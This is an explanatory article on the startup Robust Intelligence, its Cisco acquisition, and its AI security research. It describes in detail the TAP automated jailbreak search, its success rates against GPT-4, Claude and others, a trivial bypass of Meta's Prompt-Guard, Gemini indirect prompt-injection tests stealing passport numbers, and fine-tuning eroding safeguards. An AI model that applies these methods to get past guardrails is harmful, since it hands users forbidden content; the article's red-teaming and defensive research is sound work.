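# Cisco's acquisition of Robust Intelligence and the team's AI security research

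## Robust Intelligence before Cisco: testing and filtering AI models, 2019 to 2024

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco startup that sold software for testing AI models and filtering their inputs and outputs. Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor of computer science and applied mathematics, founded it in 2019 with his former student Kojin Oshiba. The networking company Cisco, already an investor, announced in August 2024 that it would buy the startup (Kovacs, *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*). It completed the purchase that autumn.

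### Why prediction errors spread

Singer encountered the problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley, where he started a company, Bidwave, to calculate what people should earn for posting advertisements on social media. Its system kept producing wrong answers. Warner tells this story in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile that Sequoia Capital, Robust Intelligence's first investor, published on its website. The profile is also the main source for Robust Intelligence's early years, so much of that history comes from a firm with a financial stake in it.

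Singer uses Google Maps to explain the fault. A machine learning model first predicts how long each stretch of road will take. A routing algorithm then adds up the predicted times and picks the fastest route, without allowing for errors in the predictions. The search can even make the effect of these errors worse, because it tends to pick roads whose travel times the model has underestimated.

At Harvard, Singer studied how badly decisions based on past data can turn out. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) considers the problem of maximizing a quantity using only past examples of it. Suppose an advertiser can pay k bloggers and wants to reach as many different readers as possible. For any set S of bloggers, let f(S) be the number of people who read at least one of them; f is called a coverage function. The advertiser doesn't know who reads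 whom and has only records of earlier campaigns, each giving a set S and its reach f(S). Coverage functions are learnable, meaning roughly that a manageable number of records is enough to predict the reach of most new sets of the same kind. Anyone who knows the full readership can also find a nearly optimal set. But Balkanski and colleagues proved that an algorithm working only from records cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reach if the number of records grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whatever distribution the records come from.

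Singer stated the conclusion more broadly in *Eliminate AI failures*, a Practical AI interview recorded in late 2021. He said that he had studied whether good algorithmic decisions are possible with imperfect models, and that "the answer is mathematically no". The theorem is narrower, and Balkanski and colleagues also identified kinds of function that an algorithm can optimize from samples, such as those in which each item adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) proposed a condition under which guarantees hold. With high probability, the predictions must be within a factor of 1 ± β of the truth at the solutions the algorithm visits, though they may be wrong elsewhere. The harm from an error therefore depends on where it occurs, which is a reason to test each model rather than distrust all models equally.

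People can also cause a model's errors deliberately. In the Practical AI interview, Singer gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist slurs within about 36 hours of its release. His other example was the house-pricing model of the American property company Zillow, which failed because conditions had changed since its training data was collected, before the pandemic. Statisticians call this problem distribution drift. Robust Intelligence treated both failures as one category of risk, though Singer said the company needed different algorithms to catch them.

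He proposed leaving the model unchanged and protecting it from outside. Training an image classifier to withstand manipulated inputs, he said, could cut its accuracy from 98% to 37%, figures he cited from memory and attributed to research two or three years old. He argued that no business would accept that loss to guard against a tiny share of bad inputs. He compared external protection to ordinary software, where the engineers who write a program don't also have to write its antivirus and firewall.

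### Stress tests and the AI firewall

The company's first product, the Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME), put this into practice in stages, which its manual describes in *RIME and machine learning*. Before releasing a model, a customer ran a set of automatic tests on it. Once the model was in use, an AI firewall checked each piece of incoming data, and further tests ran on the accumulated results. The company later called the testing "AI validation".

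A travel site might use a model to predict whether a visitor looking at a hotel will book it, based on the price, the destination, the visitor's device and the number of days before the trip. The categories below come from Robust Intelligence's *RIME model testing*, and the examples show what each would mean for such a site.

| Kind of test | What it could find on the travel site |
|---|---|
| Abnormal input | The prediction swings when a price is missing or the device is of an unknown type |
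| Attacks | Someone can flip the prediction by altering one or two fields slightly |
| Bias and fairness | The model makes more mistakes about one group of customers than about another |
| Data cleanliness | The same booking appears twice in the data |
| Distribution drift | This year's customers book much later than those in the training data |
| Subset performance | The model is accurate overall but poor for visitors on mobile phones |

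Each test returned a status of pass, fail, warning or skip. A failure also had a severity of high, medium or low, based on how much the fault changed the model's output and how often it appeared in the data. When specific records caused the problem, the software listed their row numbers. In one example from Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests*, a test on payment data failed with low severity because nine rows named an operating system that the reference data did not contain.

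A passing result was useful only if the test's limits were suitable. Another example in the same guide compares a model's accuracy across devices, which was 96.9% overall and 92.9% on mobile phones. The model passed because the test allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points. But it was wrong about 7% of the time on mobile phones, compared with 3% overall, and a customer who cared about mobile users would have wanted a tighter limit.

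The firewall used the test results. If the tests had shown that the booking prediction depended heavily on price, the firewall would monitor that field closely. In a January 2022 Calcalist interview, *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, Singer gave the example of air fares, which normally run from about $100 to $2,000, so a fare in Japanese yen stands out. The firewall could then flag the record, block it before it reached the model, or replace the odd value with a typical one. Replacing the value keeps the service running, but the prediction is then about an average customer, because the typical fare is not the one this visitor saw.

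The next part was continuous testing, in which the software regularly read the log of the model's inputs and predictions, reran the tests, and alerted the customer if accuracy slipped or the data drifted. This part was the easiest to install because it needed only the log file, but it could report a bad prediction only after the model had made it. Singer acknowledged to Practical AI that "you discover whatever it is that you test for", a limit that applied to the whole arrangement. But he told Calcalist that the firewall could have detected Zillow's failure in advance. He was selling the product and speaking in hindsight, although drift in housing data is the kind of change the tests looked for.

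### Building the company, 2019 to 2022

Most accounts, including the company's own page introducing its founders, date the founding of Robust Intelligence to 2019. A 2024 report in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist gives 2021, but in an earlier Calcalist article, *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, Shulman (2021) put the founding two years before December 2021. Shulman also lists three funding rounds totaling $44 million: $3 million before the pandemic and $11 million in March 2020, both led by Sequoia, and $30 million in December 2021, led by the investment firm Tiger Global.

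Robust Intelligence attracted investors faster than customers. According to Warner, Singer offered the bank JPMorgan Chase a pilot in late 2019, and the bank declined after one of its engineers saw no current need for such a product. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former Google executive, then introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security, who promised a budget in six months, but the pandemic began a month later.

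Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold approach on LinkedIn. Expedia's vice president of data science wanted the software for quality control at least as much as for security, because many of his researchers had doctorates but little coding experience. Robust Intelligence had shown him a realistic mock-up made in a design program but had not yet built the product, and its engineers hoped the contract negotiation would be slow enough for them to build it. Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve staff left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had won only one customer. The remaining five delivered on time. JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte and Intuit later became customers.

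Parts of the profile's story don't fit other reports. When the startup announced its first $14 million, Global Venturing reported that it had 15 staff and 10 clients. Those clients may have included companies on unpaid trials, which would reconcile the two reports, but the profile's version is also more dramatic. In December 2021 Shulman reported about 50 developers and dozens of clients, including PayPal and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine. A month later Calcalist reported that sales had reached tens of millions of dollars, without citing financial accounts.

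One early customer, a supplier of fraud-detection models to banks, installed the firewall and found that its models went wrong when the country code of a transfer arrived in lower-case letters, as Singer recounted in Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*. The data came from several systems, and its format had changed along the way without any attack.

### The turn to language models

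In January 2023 Singer took his team to Las Vegas to celebrate a seven-figure contract that he expected to sign with a consulting firm. The firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where people were talking about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and now doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were still relevant. Other customers also froze their spending on predictive AI, according to Warner. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a firewall for language models in six weeks. Within six months the whole company was working on it.

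Text has no normal range to check against, as a fare does, so the firewall now had to assess the purpose of a piece of text. For this, the company used classifiers, models that it trained to recognize threats. Datadog's *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall* describes a version that inspected users' prompts for personal data and for prompt injection, which is text meant to override the developer's instructions to the model. It could also check the model's replies. Such a firewall is one kind of guardrail, a term for any safeguard against harmful output, whether developers train it into the model or add it around the outside.

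Testing also changed, and adopted terms from computer security. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and it is automated when software devises the attacks. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker with black-box access, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot, can send prompts and read the replies but cannot see the model's parameters. Testers usually measure results by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test for which the attack obtained the forbidden answer. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as an answer, so rates from different tests are hard to compare.

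By 2024 Robust Intelligence was selling validation and protection as a pair. A customer pointed the software at a model, and automated red teaming, including the startup's own method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), looked for four groups of failure:

- abuse, such as hate speech or malicious code
- leaks of private data
- false or off-topic answers
- overload, including attacks that run up computing costs

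The results then set the firewall's rules for that model, much as the stress tests had for predictive models. In *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, Robust Intelligence promised the greatest performance of any guardrail product but gave no comparative figures with the claim.

### Published findings, 2023 and 2024

Robust Intelligence published figures and examples about other firms' guardrails. In May 2023 it examined NeMo Guardrails, free software from the chipmaker NVIDIA for keeping chatbots on topic. Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) describes a sample bot that was built to discuss only a US jobs report but answered questions about the Franco-Prussian War. NVIDIA had warned that its examples were not ready-made safety features. According to a Financial Times article preserved in the AI Incident Database, the startup nevertheless advised its clients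 to avoid the software, and NVIDIA told it that one of the root causes had been fixed.

A year later, Robust Intelligence tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a small Meta model that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reports that the model caught all 450 harmful prompts in a test, but only 0.2% of them after a simple change to the text. Meta acknowledged the problem and began work on a fix. Robust Intelligence sold a competing product in both cases, but the two vendors' responses support the substance of its findings.

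Robust Intelligence's research on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialized material, grew out of work for its first paying language-model customer. In May 2024 Robust Intelligence (2024) announced that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the new material was harmless. The team had tested 250 jailbreak prompts on Meta's Llama-2-7B and on three versions that Microsoft researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law. Human graders scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 4. According to the full write-up, Cisco's *Fine-tuning LLMs breaks their safety and security alignment*, 1.6% of the original model's replies scored above 1, compared with 26% to 28% for the adapted versions.

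The headline claim that the adapted models were "over 22 times more likely" to produce harm overstates the difference. The ratio of the percentages is about 17, while 22 is the ratio of the odds, in which each percentage is first divided by 100 minus itself. The effect is large either way, but others had reported it earlier. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) had warned policymakers in January that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training. The startup's test added evidence from published models that companies might use.

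Two employees, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, also helped write a taxonomy for NIST, the US standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. The March 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists Fordyce and Anderson under Cisco.

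## Tree of Attacks with Pruning: the 2023 paper with Yale

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is Robust Intelligence's best-known research. The company and Yale University released it in December 2023, and it appeared a year later at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed to find jailbreaks with only black-box access and no human help, using prompts that read as ordinary language. Many earlier automated attacks needed the target model's parameters and produced meaningless strings that a simple filter could catch.

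### How the search works

TAP uses three language models. The target is the model under test, the attacker writes prompts, and the evaluator checks the prompts and grades the target's answers. Researchers call a model that decides whether an attack has worked a judge model. Starting from one harmful request, TAP repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt, after reading the earlier attempts on that line and the target's answers.
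2. The evaluator discards variations that no longer ask for the same thing. If the original request was about cutting down a stop sign, a question about repairing a fallen one is off topic.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the prompts with the highest scores and drops the rest.

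In the experiments, the attacker wrote four variations of each prompt, at most ten prompts were kept after each round, and the search lasted at most ten rounds. The target received at most four prompts in the first round, 16 in the second, and 40 in each later round. The total could not exceed 4 × 10 × 10 = 400, and it was usually under 30.

TAP builds on Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Patrick Chao and colleagues published earlier in 2023. PAIR also uses an attacker model to rewrite a prompt in response to the target's refusal, but it produces only one new version at each step and does no pruning. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR worked best as many separate attempts of three queries each, so Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with that version.

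### Results on nine models

The main test used AdvBench Subset, a list of 50 harmful requests that PAIR's designers had compiled. The targets were nine models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers also labeled them by hand. The table shows the share of requests for which each method succeeded, by each measure.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, human labels | PAIR, human labels |
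|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% |

TAP also usually needed fewer queries than PAIR. Against GPT-4, it averaged 28.8 queries per request, compared with 39.6 for PAIR. (The paper's introduction gives 37.7 for PAIR, but its results table lists that figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Against GPT-4o, TAP averaged 16.2 and PAIR 40.3. Claude 3 Opus was harder to jailbreak. TAP succeeded on 60% of requests but averaged 116 queries per request, about twice as many as PAIR.

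TAP succeeded on only two of 50 requests against Llama-2-7B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) reached 54% on the same model, so Llama-2-7B was not immune to jailbreaks in general. GCG is a white-box method, which uses the target's parameters to work out which changes to a prompt will help. It can't attack a closed model such as GPT-4 directly, and it used about 256,000 queries per request. Robust Intelligence's publicity obscured TAP's poor result on Llama-2-7B. In Help Net Security's *Researchers automated jailbreaking of LLMs with other LLMs*, its researchers named Llama-2 beside GPT-4 as a model that TAP could induce to produce hundreds of harmful answers "in mere minutes".

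A second set of 123 requests gave similar results. TAP succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4, and PAIR on 60%. The team created these requests only after finishing the first experiments, so it could not have tuned TAP to them. But a language model wrote them as variants of the original 50, which makes them a weak test of whether TAP works on different kinds of request.

Mehrotra and colleagues then added Llama-Guard, a Meta model that inspects each answer and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. TAP's success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 90% to 84%, while PAIR's fell from 60% to 39%. Against GPT-4o, TAP stayed above 90% but needed 50 queries instead of 16. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate fell further, from 60% to 44%, but PAIR's doubled from 24% to 48%. A filter shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the rise suggests that scores from 50 requests can vary a lot between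 runs.

### What branching and pruning contribute

To find out which parts of TAP mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again.

| Version | Successes out of 50 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 42 | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 36 | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 24 | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the success. The version without it made up to 40 separate attempts at each request, and one success was enough. Trying several continuations of the same attempt evidently worked better than starting again.

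Off-topic pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. When it was removed, the number sent more than doubled, and there were six fewer successes out of 50. The likely reason for the drop is that only ten prompts survive each round, so off-topic ones can displace useful ones, but it could also be chance.

Another test in the appendix suggests that ranking the answers adds little. The researchers replaced the ten-point scale with a yes or no. All failed answers then scored the same, so TAP had no basis for choosing which ten prompts to keep. It still succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 84% for the full scale. With shorter instructions for the attacker, it succeeded on 82%, so its advantage over PAIR (44%) doesn't seem to depend on careful wording either.

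### Errors by the judge model

Mehrotra and colleagues found that the GPT-4 judge had a false positive rate of 13%, meaning it sometimes accepted an answer that was not a jailbreak. These errors matter more in a search than in a single test. TAP stops at the first answer the judge accepts, so each further attempt is another chance to record a false success.

If the judge wrongly accepted each failed answer with a probability of 13%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success after n failures would be 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is about 50% after five failures and 75% after ten. The real errors can't have been this evenly spread, because TAP sent Llama-2-7B an average of 66 prompts per request and the judge accepted an answer for only two of the 50 requests. Plain refusals are easy to recognize, so the mistakes were probably on borderline answers, such as those that sound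 cooperative but leave out the substance.

With human labels, TAP's average success rate across the nine models falls from 78% to 66%, and PAIR's from 58% to 53%. TAP's lead therefore shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 13, and against GPT-4 from 30 points to 14. TAP is still the better method on every target, but the headline figures overstate its lead.

The researchers assigned these labels themselves, although they hid which method had produced each answer. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 58% under these labels but 44% under the judge's. That gap is hard to reconcile with the judge's reported false negative rate of zero, unless the human graders applied a looser standard.

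A poor evaluator can also make TAP fail, because a false success ends the search before it reaches a real one. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP stopped after about four queries and its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, still graded by GPT-4, fell from 84% to 4%. In the main experiment, GPT-4 both guided the search and graded its results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) warned in *HarmBench* that evaluating an attack on the measure it optimizes "can lead to substantial gaming", and found that several earlier papers had done this.

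### The argument over publishing

In the conference version, Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledged that TAP could help people obtain harmful content with fewer resources. They argued that open research brings more attention and money to protecting models, and that developers could use the prompts TAP finds in safety training. They reported their findings to the organizations concerned and printed only a handful of successful prompts. They released the code, but said that using it required some technical knowledge.

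The objection is that TAP makes misuse easier and cheaper, and the paper's figures support it. TAP needs only a few more lines of code than PAIR and no special hardware if the models are available online. It cost less than $3 per harmful request. Withholding most of the prompts offers limited protection when the code can produce new ones. A successful prompt can also work on other models. Of 45 prompts that worked on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o, but only five worked on Claude 3 Opus.

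Telling developers first also helps less here than in ordinary software security, where a researcher can wait for a patch before publishing. The TAP team saw no obvious fix, according to Help Net Security, so it had no clear date to wait for. But PAIR was already public, and Dark Reading's *Researchers Use AI to Jailbreak ChatGPT, Other LLMs* (2023) described TAP as the latest in a growing series of such methods. Keeping TAP secret would have withheld an improvement to a known attack and deprived developers of a way to test their models. Robust Intelligence also had a commercial reason to publish.

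### Use by Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA

Google DeepMind provides the clearest example of defensive use. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted TAP to test whether instructions hidden in an email or calendar entry could make Google's Gemini model send a user's private information to an attacker. The tests used fictional information.

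The team testing Gemini had to change how TAP scored its attempts. A harmful answer can be partly complete, but Gemini either sends the passport number to the attacker or doesn't. The team therefore scored each attempt by how many edits separated Gemini's output from the exact command the attacker wanted. The final test checked for the command itself, so a judge model couldn't mistake harmless text for a successful attack.

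TAP succeeded nearly every time against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 in almost all settings. Google then used TAP and two other methods to find examples of attacks, generated thousands more from them, and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the instructions in them. When Google ran TAP again, its success rate at stealing passport numbers through email had fallen from 99.8% to 53.6%. The rate fell only from 100% to 94.6% through the calendar, which Google had left out of the training. Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced the calendar figure to 6.2%, but such a warning can also block sharing that the user wants.

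Shi and colleagues also replayed attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which made the new model look much safer than it was. A developer therefore has to run the search again on each new model.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, recorded a 16.2% increase in TAP's success from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, while two other attacks became less effective. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

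OpenAI's GPT-5 resisted attacks better in a similar test. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), two versions of TAP succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of attempts, and GCG attacks developed on open models succeeded in less than 1%. But the second version of TAP still compromised 30% of the task pairs in the test, a figure that matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

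TAP is also part of two free testing kits. Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)* describes it as an attack strategy in PyRIT, the company's kit. NVIDIA's garak uses Robust Intelligence's own code and offers PAIR as a special case of TAP. Because the full search needs two extra models, garak leaves it off by default and replays stored TAP prompts. Replaying takes less computation, but Google's experience suggests that old prompts can make a new model look safer than it is. *AMT-X* (2026) criticizes both kits for relying on a single general-purpose judge, so users may also face TAP's measurement problem.

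### Results on newer models

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different ways of evaluating automated attacks, and found that changing only the length of the target model's answers could shift some scores by up to 30%. They built HarmBench, a shared set of 510 harmful behaviors with a standard grading procedure. They used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, and found that no attack worked well on all of them.

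Later comparisons of TAP and PAIR have had mixed results. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested many combinations of attacker and target models on 50 HarmBench requests and ranked TAP first overall. But in *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test based on US criminal law, TAP was clearly weaker than PAIR on two small open models. On one of them, Gemma-2B, TAP barely improved on the baseline for most categories of crime.

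*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate for TAP of 36% against GPT-4o, far below the original 94%, and 17% against Claude Sonnet 4. Against Llama 2, however, it reports 34%, compared with 4% originally. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the choice of requests, attacker and judge can affect the success rate as much as the target does.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) graded the same eight attacks on three models using three different procedures, and the average success rate was 20%, 27% or 68% depending on the procedure. Which attack did best also depended on the procedure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic graders with human labels and found that some matched those labels much better than others.

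The largest of these tests on recent models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

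These rates are far below the 60% for Claude 3 Opus, perhaps partly because the models are safer. But Franco also used a much smaller search, limited to 36 queries per request by the original formula (4 × 3 × 3), while TAP had needed an average of 116 against Claude 3 Opus. Franco also used stricter grading and different requests.

The panel rejected about 46% of TAP's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 and 40% against Fable 5. Relying on a single judge would have nearly doubled the measured success rate against Opus 4.8. False positives matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the accepted answers when real jailbreaks are rare. But the panel members disagreed, with one confirming only 20% of the answers it saw and another 66.5%. Franco had no large human review to determine which was right.

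The ranking of the three models is also uncertain. Fable 5 gave no answer to many prompts. Among prompts that were answered, TAP's success rate was 10.1% against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the higher rate against that model.

More than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, when the attacker wrote several versions of a request without any earlier refusals to learn from. Later rounds of the tree search produced progressively fewer successes.

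## The purchase, and what became of the team and its products

Cisco was an investor in Robust Intelligence before it bought the company. *Robust Intelligence*, a page by Cisco's venture arm, Cisco Investments, lists Cisco among the organizations that trusted the startup's product. Singer had also met his first paying language-model customer at a Cisco conference. In June 2024 Cisco announced a $1 billion fund for AI companies, and CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* attributes the purchase to that fund's activities.

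Tom Gillis, the head of Cisco's security business, announced the deal in a post on August 26, 2024. On September 24, Cisco added a note to the post saying it had completed the purchase (Cisco, 2024). Cisco's later page about the startup dates the purchase to October 2024, but the September note was written at the time of the deal.

### Reasons for the deal

Cisco wanted to check AI traffic inside the security and networking products its customers already used. Gillis wrote that the startup's technology would fit into existing data flows and let Cisco see all of a customer's AI traffic. A separate AI firewall protects only the models that someone has connected to it, while a check in the network can also cover applications the security team has overlooked, if their traffic passes through Cisco's products.

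According to Warner, Singer sold Robust Intelligence because he saw that language models were spreading faster than the company could grow, and he accepted Cisco's bid after receiving three other offers. He hoped that the startup's firewall would eventually protect every AI application whose traffic crossed Cisco's equipment. BMW, an early customer after the deal, wanted help securing an AI-powered concept car.

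### The price

Cisco did not disclose the price. Warner's profile, published by Sequoia, puts the bid at $400 million. That would be up to twice the startup's valuation in its last funding round, which CTech estimated at more than $200 million.

Cisco's accounts suggest a lower figure than Sequoia's. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists $225 million in purchase consideration for all the acquisitions Cisco completed in the three months to October 26, 2024. In its earnings release, Cisco (2024) named two: Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, which made security software for cloud applications. The amount booked for Robust Intelligence can't have exceeded $225 million, so it was at least $175 million below Sequoia's figure.

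Retention pay may explain the gap. When a buyer promises employees money only if they stay, accountants generally treat it as wages for future work and leave it out of the purchase price, though the sellers may still count it as part of the deal. Cisco booked $297 million of acquisition-related pay that quarter and expected up to $1.3 billion more in later periods. Those totals also cover other acquisitions, and Cisco did not say how much was for Robust Intelligence's staff, so the filing is not enough to confirm or rule out a total package of $400 million. Sequoia, as an investor, also had an interest in a high reported price.

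In the same filing, Cisco valued the two companies' technology at $93 million and their customer relationships at $12 million. It recorded another $134 million as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to particular assets, and attributed it mainly to expected synergies. Subtracting net liabilities of $14 million gives the $225 million total. Cisco expected the technology to stay useful for four years on average.

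### AI Defense

Less than four months after completing the purchase, Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense, a product for finding, testing and guarding AI systems, with sales to begin in March 2025. It shows a company which outside AI tools its employees use, blocks those the company has not approved and tries to stop confidential data from leaking. It also looks for weaknesses in the AI applications the company builds and protects those applications in use.

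The May 2026 data sheet from Cisco (2026) divides the protection of a company's own applications into four parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cloud visibility | Finds the AI models and agents in a company's cloud accounts, including unapproved ones |
| Supply chain risk management | Scans model files, code repositories and connected tools for malicious code and other hidden risks |
| Model and application validation | Attacks the system automatically and reports its weaknesses |
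| Runtime protection | Inspects prompts, replies and agents' actions, and blocks those that break a rule |

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, so a firewall now needs to check how they use those tools as well as what they write. For example, a bank's agent that can look up accounts and send payments might write a harmless reply to a customer while using the payment tool without permission. AI Defense therefore also inspects the agent's requests to its tools, and the bank can list which tools to allow or block.

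Validation tests a model against more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories, including at least 45 kinds of prompt injection and 50 categories of unsafe content. These numbers measure the breadth of the tests, not the share of real weaknesses they find. AI Defense then recommends guardrails for the model based on the results.

This kind of firewall reads everything users type, some of which may be confidential. Customers can run AI Defense in their own private cloud or data center, and Cisco then receives only the information it needs to manage the software.

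### Standard and adaptive red teaming

AI Defense offers two kinds of automated red teaming, according to Chang and Varakantam's *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (2026). Standard red teaming runs a fixed range of common attacks, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract private data, and takes minutes. In adaptive red teaming, the customer describes in plain language what the system must not do. The software then examines the system, writes attacks tailored to it, and refines them or changes tactics based on the replies.

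A standard test of an airline's booking assistant might check whether it can be made to write hate speech, while an adaptive test could check whether a passenger can talk it into a refund that the fare doesn't allow. The standard test is better for comparing models because each faces the same attacks. The adaptive test can find faults that matter to one business, but only if that business thinks to ask about them. Singer had acknowledged the same limit in the startup's first product.

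On November 9, 2026, Cisco announced that it would add Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to adaptive red teaming. Mythos will help to analyze the target, plan the tests and write the attacks, much as the attacker model does in TAP. Cisco set three conditions:

- customers can test only systems they have permission to test
- each test is tied to a named operator
- the software keeps full records for later audit

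Customers choose the target and the objective but cannot send their own prompts to Mythos. DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software and platform group, said the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where Cisco controls what it can reach (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*). These limits matter because an attack that works in an authorized test could also work for a criminal. They are stricter than those on TAP, whose code anyone can download, but they depend on Cisco checking that a customer has permission to test the target.

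Sampath called the addition "a game changer" for firms that resell Cisco's products, though it was not yet on sale at the time. Cisco planned to offer it first to selected enterprises and then to other qualified customers, but the dates and regions could still change.

Narcisi reports that AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers by then, compared with the dozens that Robust Intelligence had in late 2021. To reach smaller users as well, Cisco launched Explorer Edition in March 2026, a self-service version that lets developers test their own models and applications with the same validation software (Cisco, 2026).

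### How much of AI Defense came from the startup

On its page about Robust Intelligence, Cisco calls the startup "foundational" to AI Defense. At the product's launch, Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, described the startup's technology as the "core secret sauce" that Cisco used to design AI Defense, according to CRN Asia's *Cisco amplifies AI Security with AI Defense*. In slides shown at a 2025 conference, Cisco presents TAP under model validation and credits it to Robust Intelligence.

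Cisco did not name the startup in the official launch release, however. It emphasized its ability to see network traffic and the threat data from Talos, its security research group. According to heise online's *AI Defense*, the product also draws on Armorblox, another company Cisco had bought.

These accounts are compatible if they refer to different parts of the product. Validation and runtime protection closely match the two products Robust Intelligence was already selling, including the use of test results to set the firewall's rules. The short time between purchase and launch also suggests that Cisco started with working software. Controlling employees' use of outside tools and enforcing rules across a network rely on Cisco's existing products. Cisco has not quantified the startup's share, but its statements support crediting Robust Intelligence with the core of the testing and filtering,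 but not the whole product.

### Foundation AI and its security models

The second result of the purchase was Foundation AI, a research group that Cisco announced in April 2025. According to Cisco's launch post, the group grew out of the Robust Intelligence team, which had spent the six months since the purchase on this work. Foundation AI mainly aims to use AI to protect computer systems in general, but it also continues some work on the security of AI itself.

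In its launch post, Foundation AI argued that security analysts have more work than they can handle, but that general-purpose models are poorly suited to help. Real security incidents are rare and often secret, so there is little good training data. Many security teams also can't send their data to an outside AI service. Foundation AI decided to release most of its work openly so that these teams could run the models on their own machines and adapt them.

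Foundation AI's first model, Foundation-sec-8b, has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Foundation AI built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on cybersecurity text. Cisco said the model matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on cybersecurity tests and was much cheaper to run.

A version that follows instructions came out in August 2025. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) found that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Llama model of the same size at matching descriptions of software vulnerabilities to the type of flaw behind them. On several other security tests, it was among the best models of its size.

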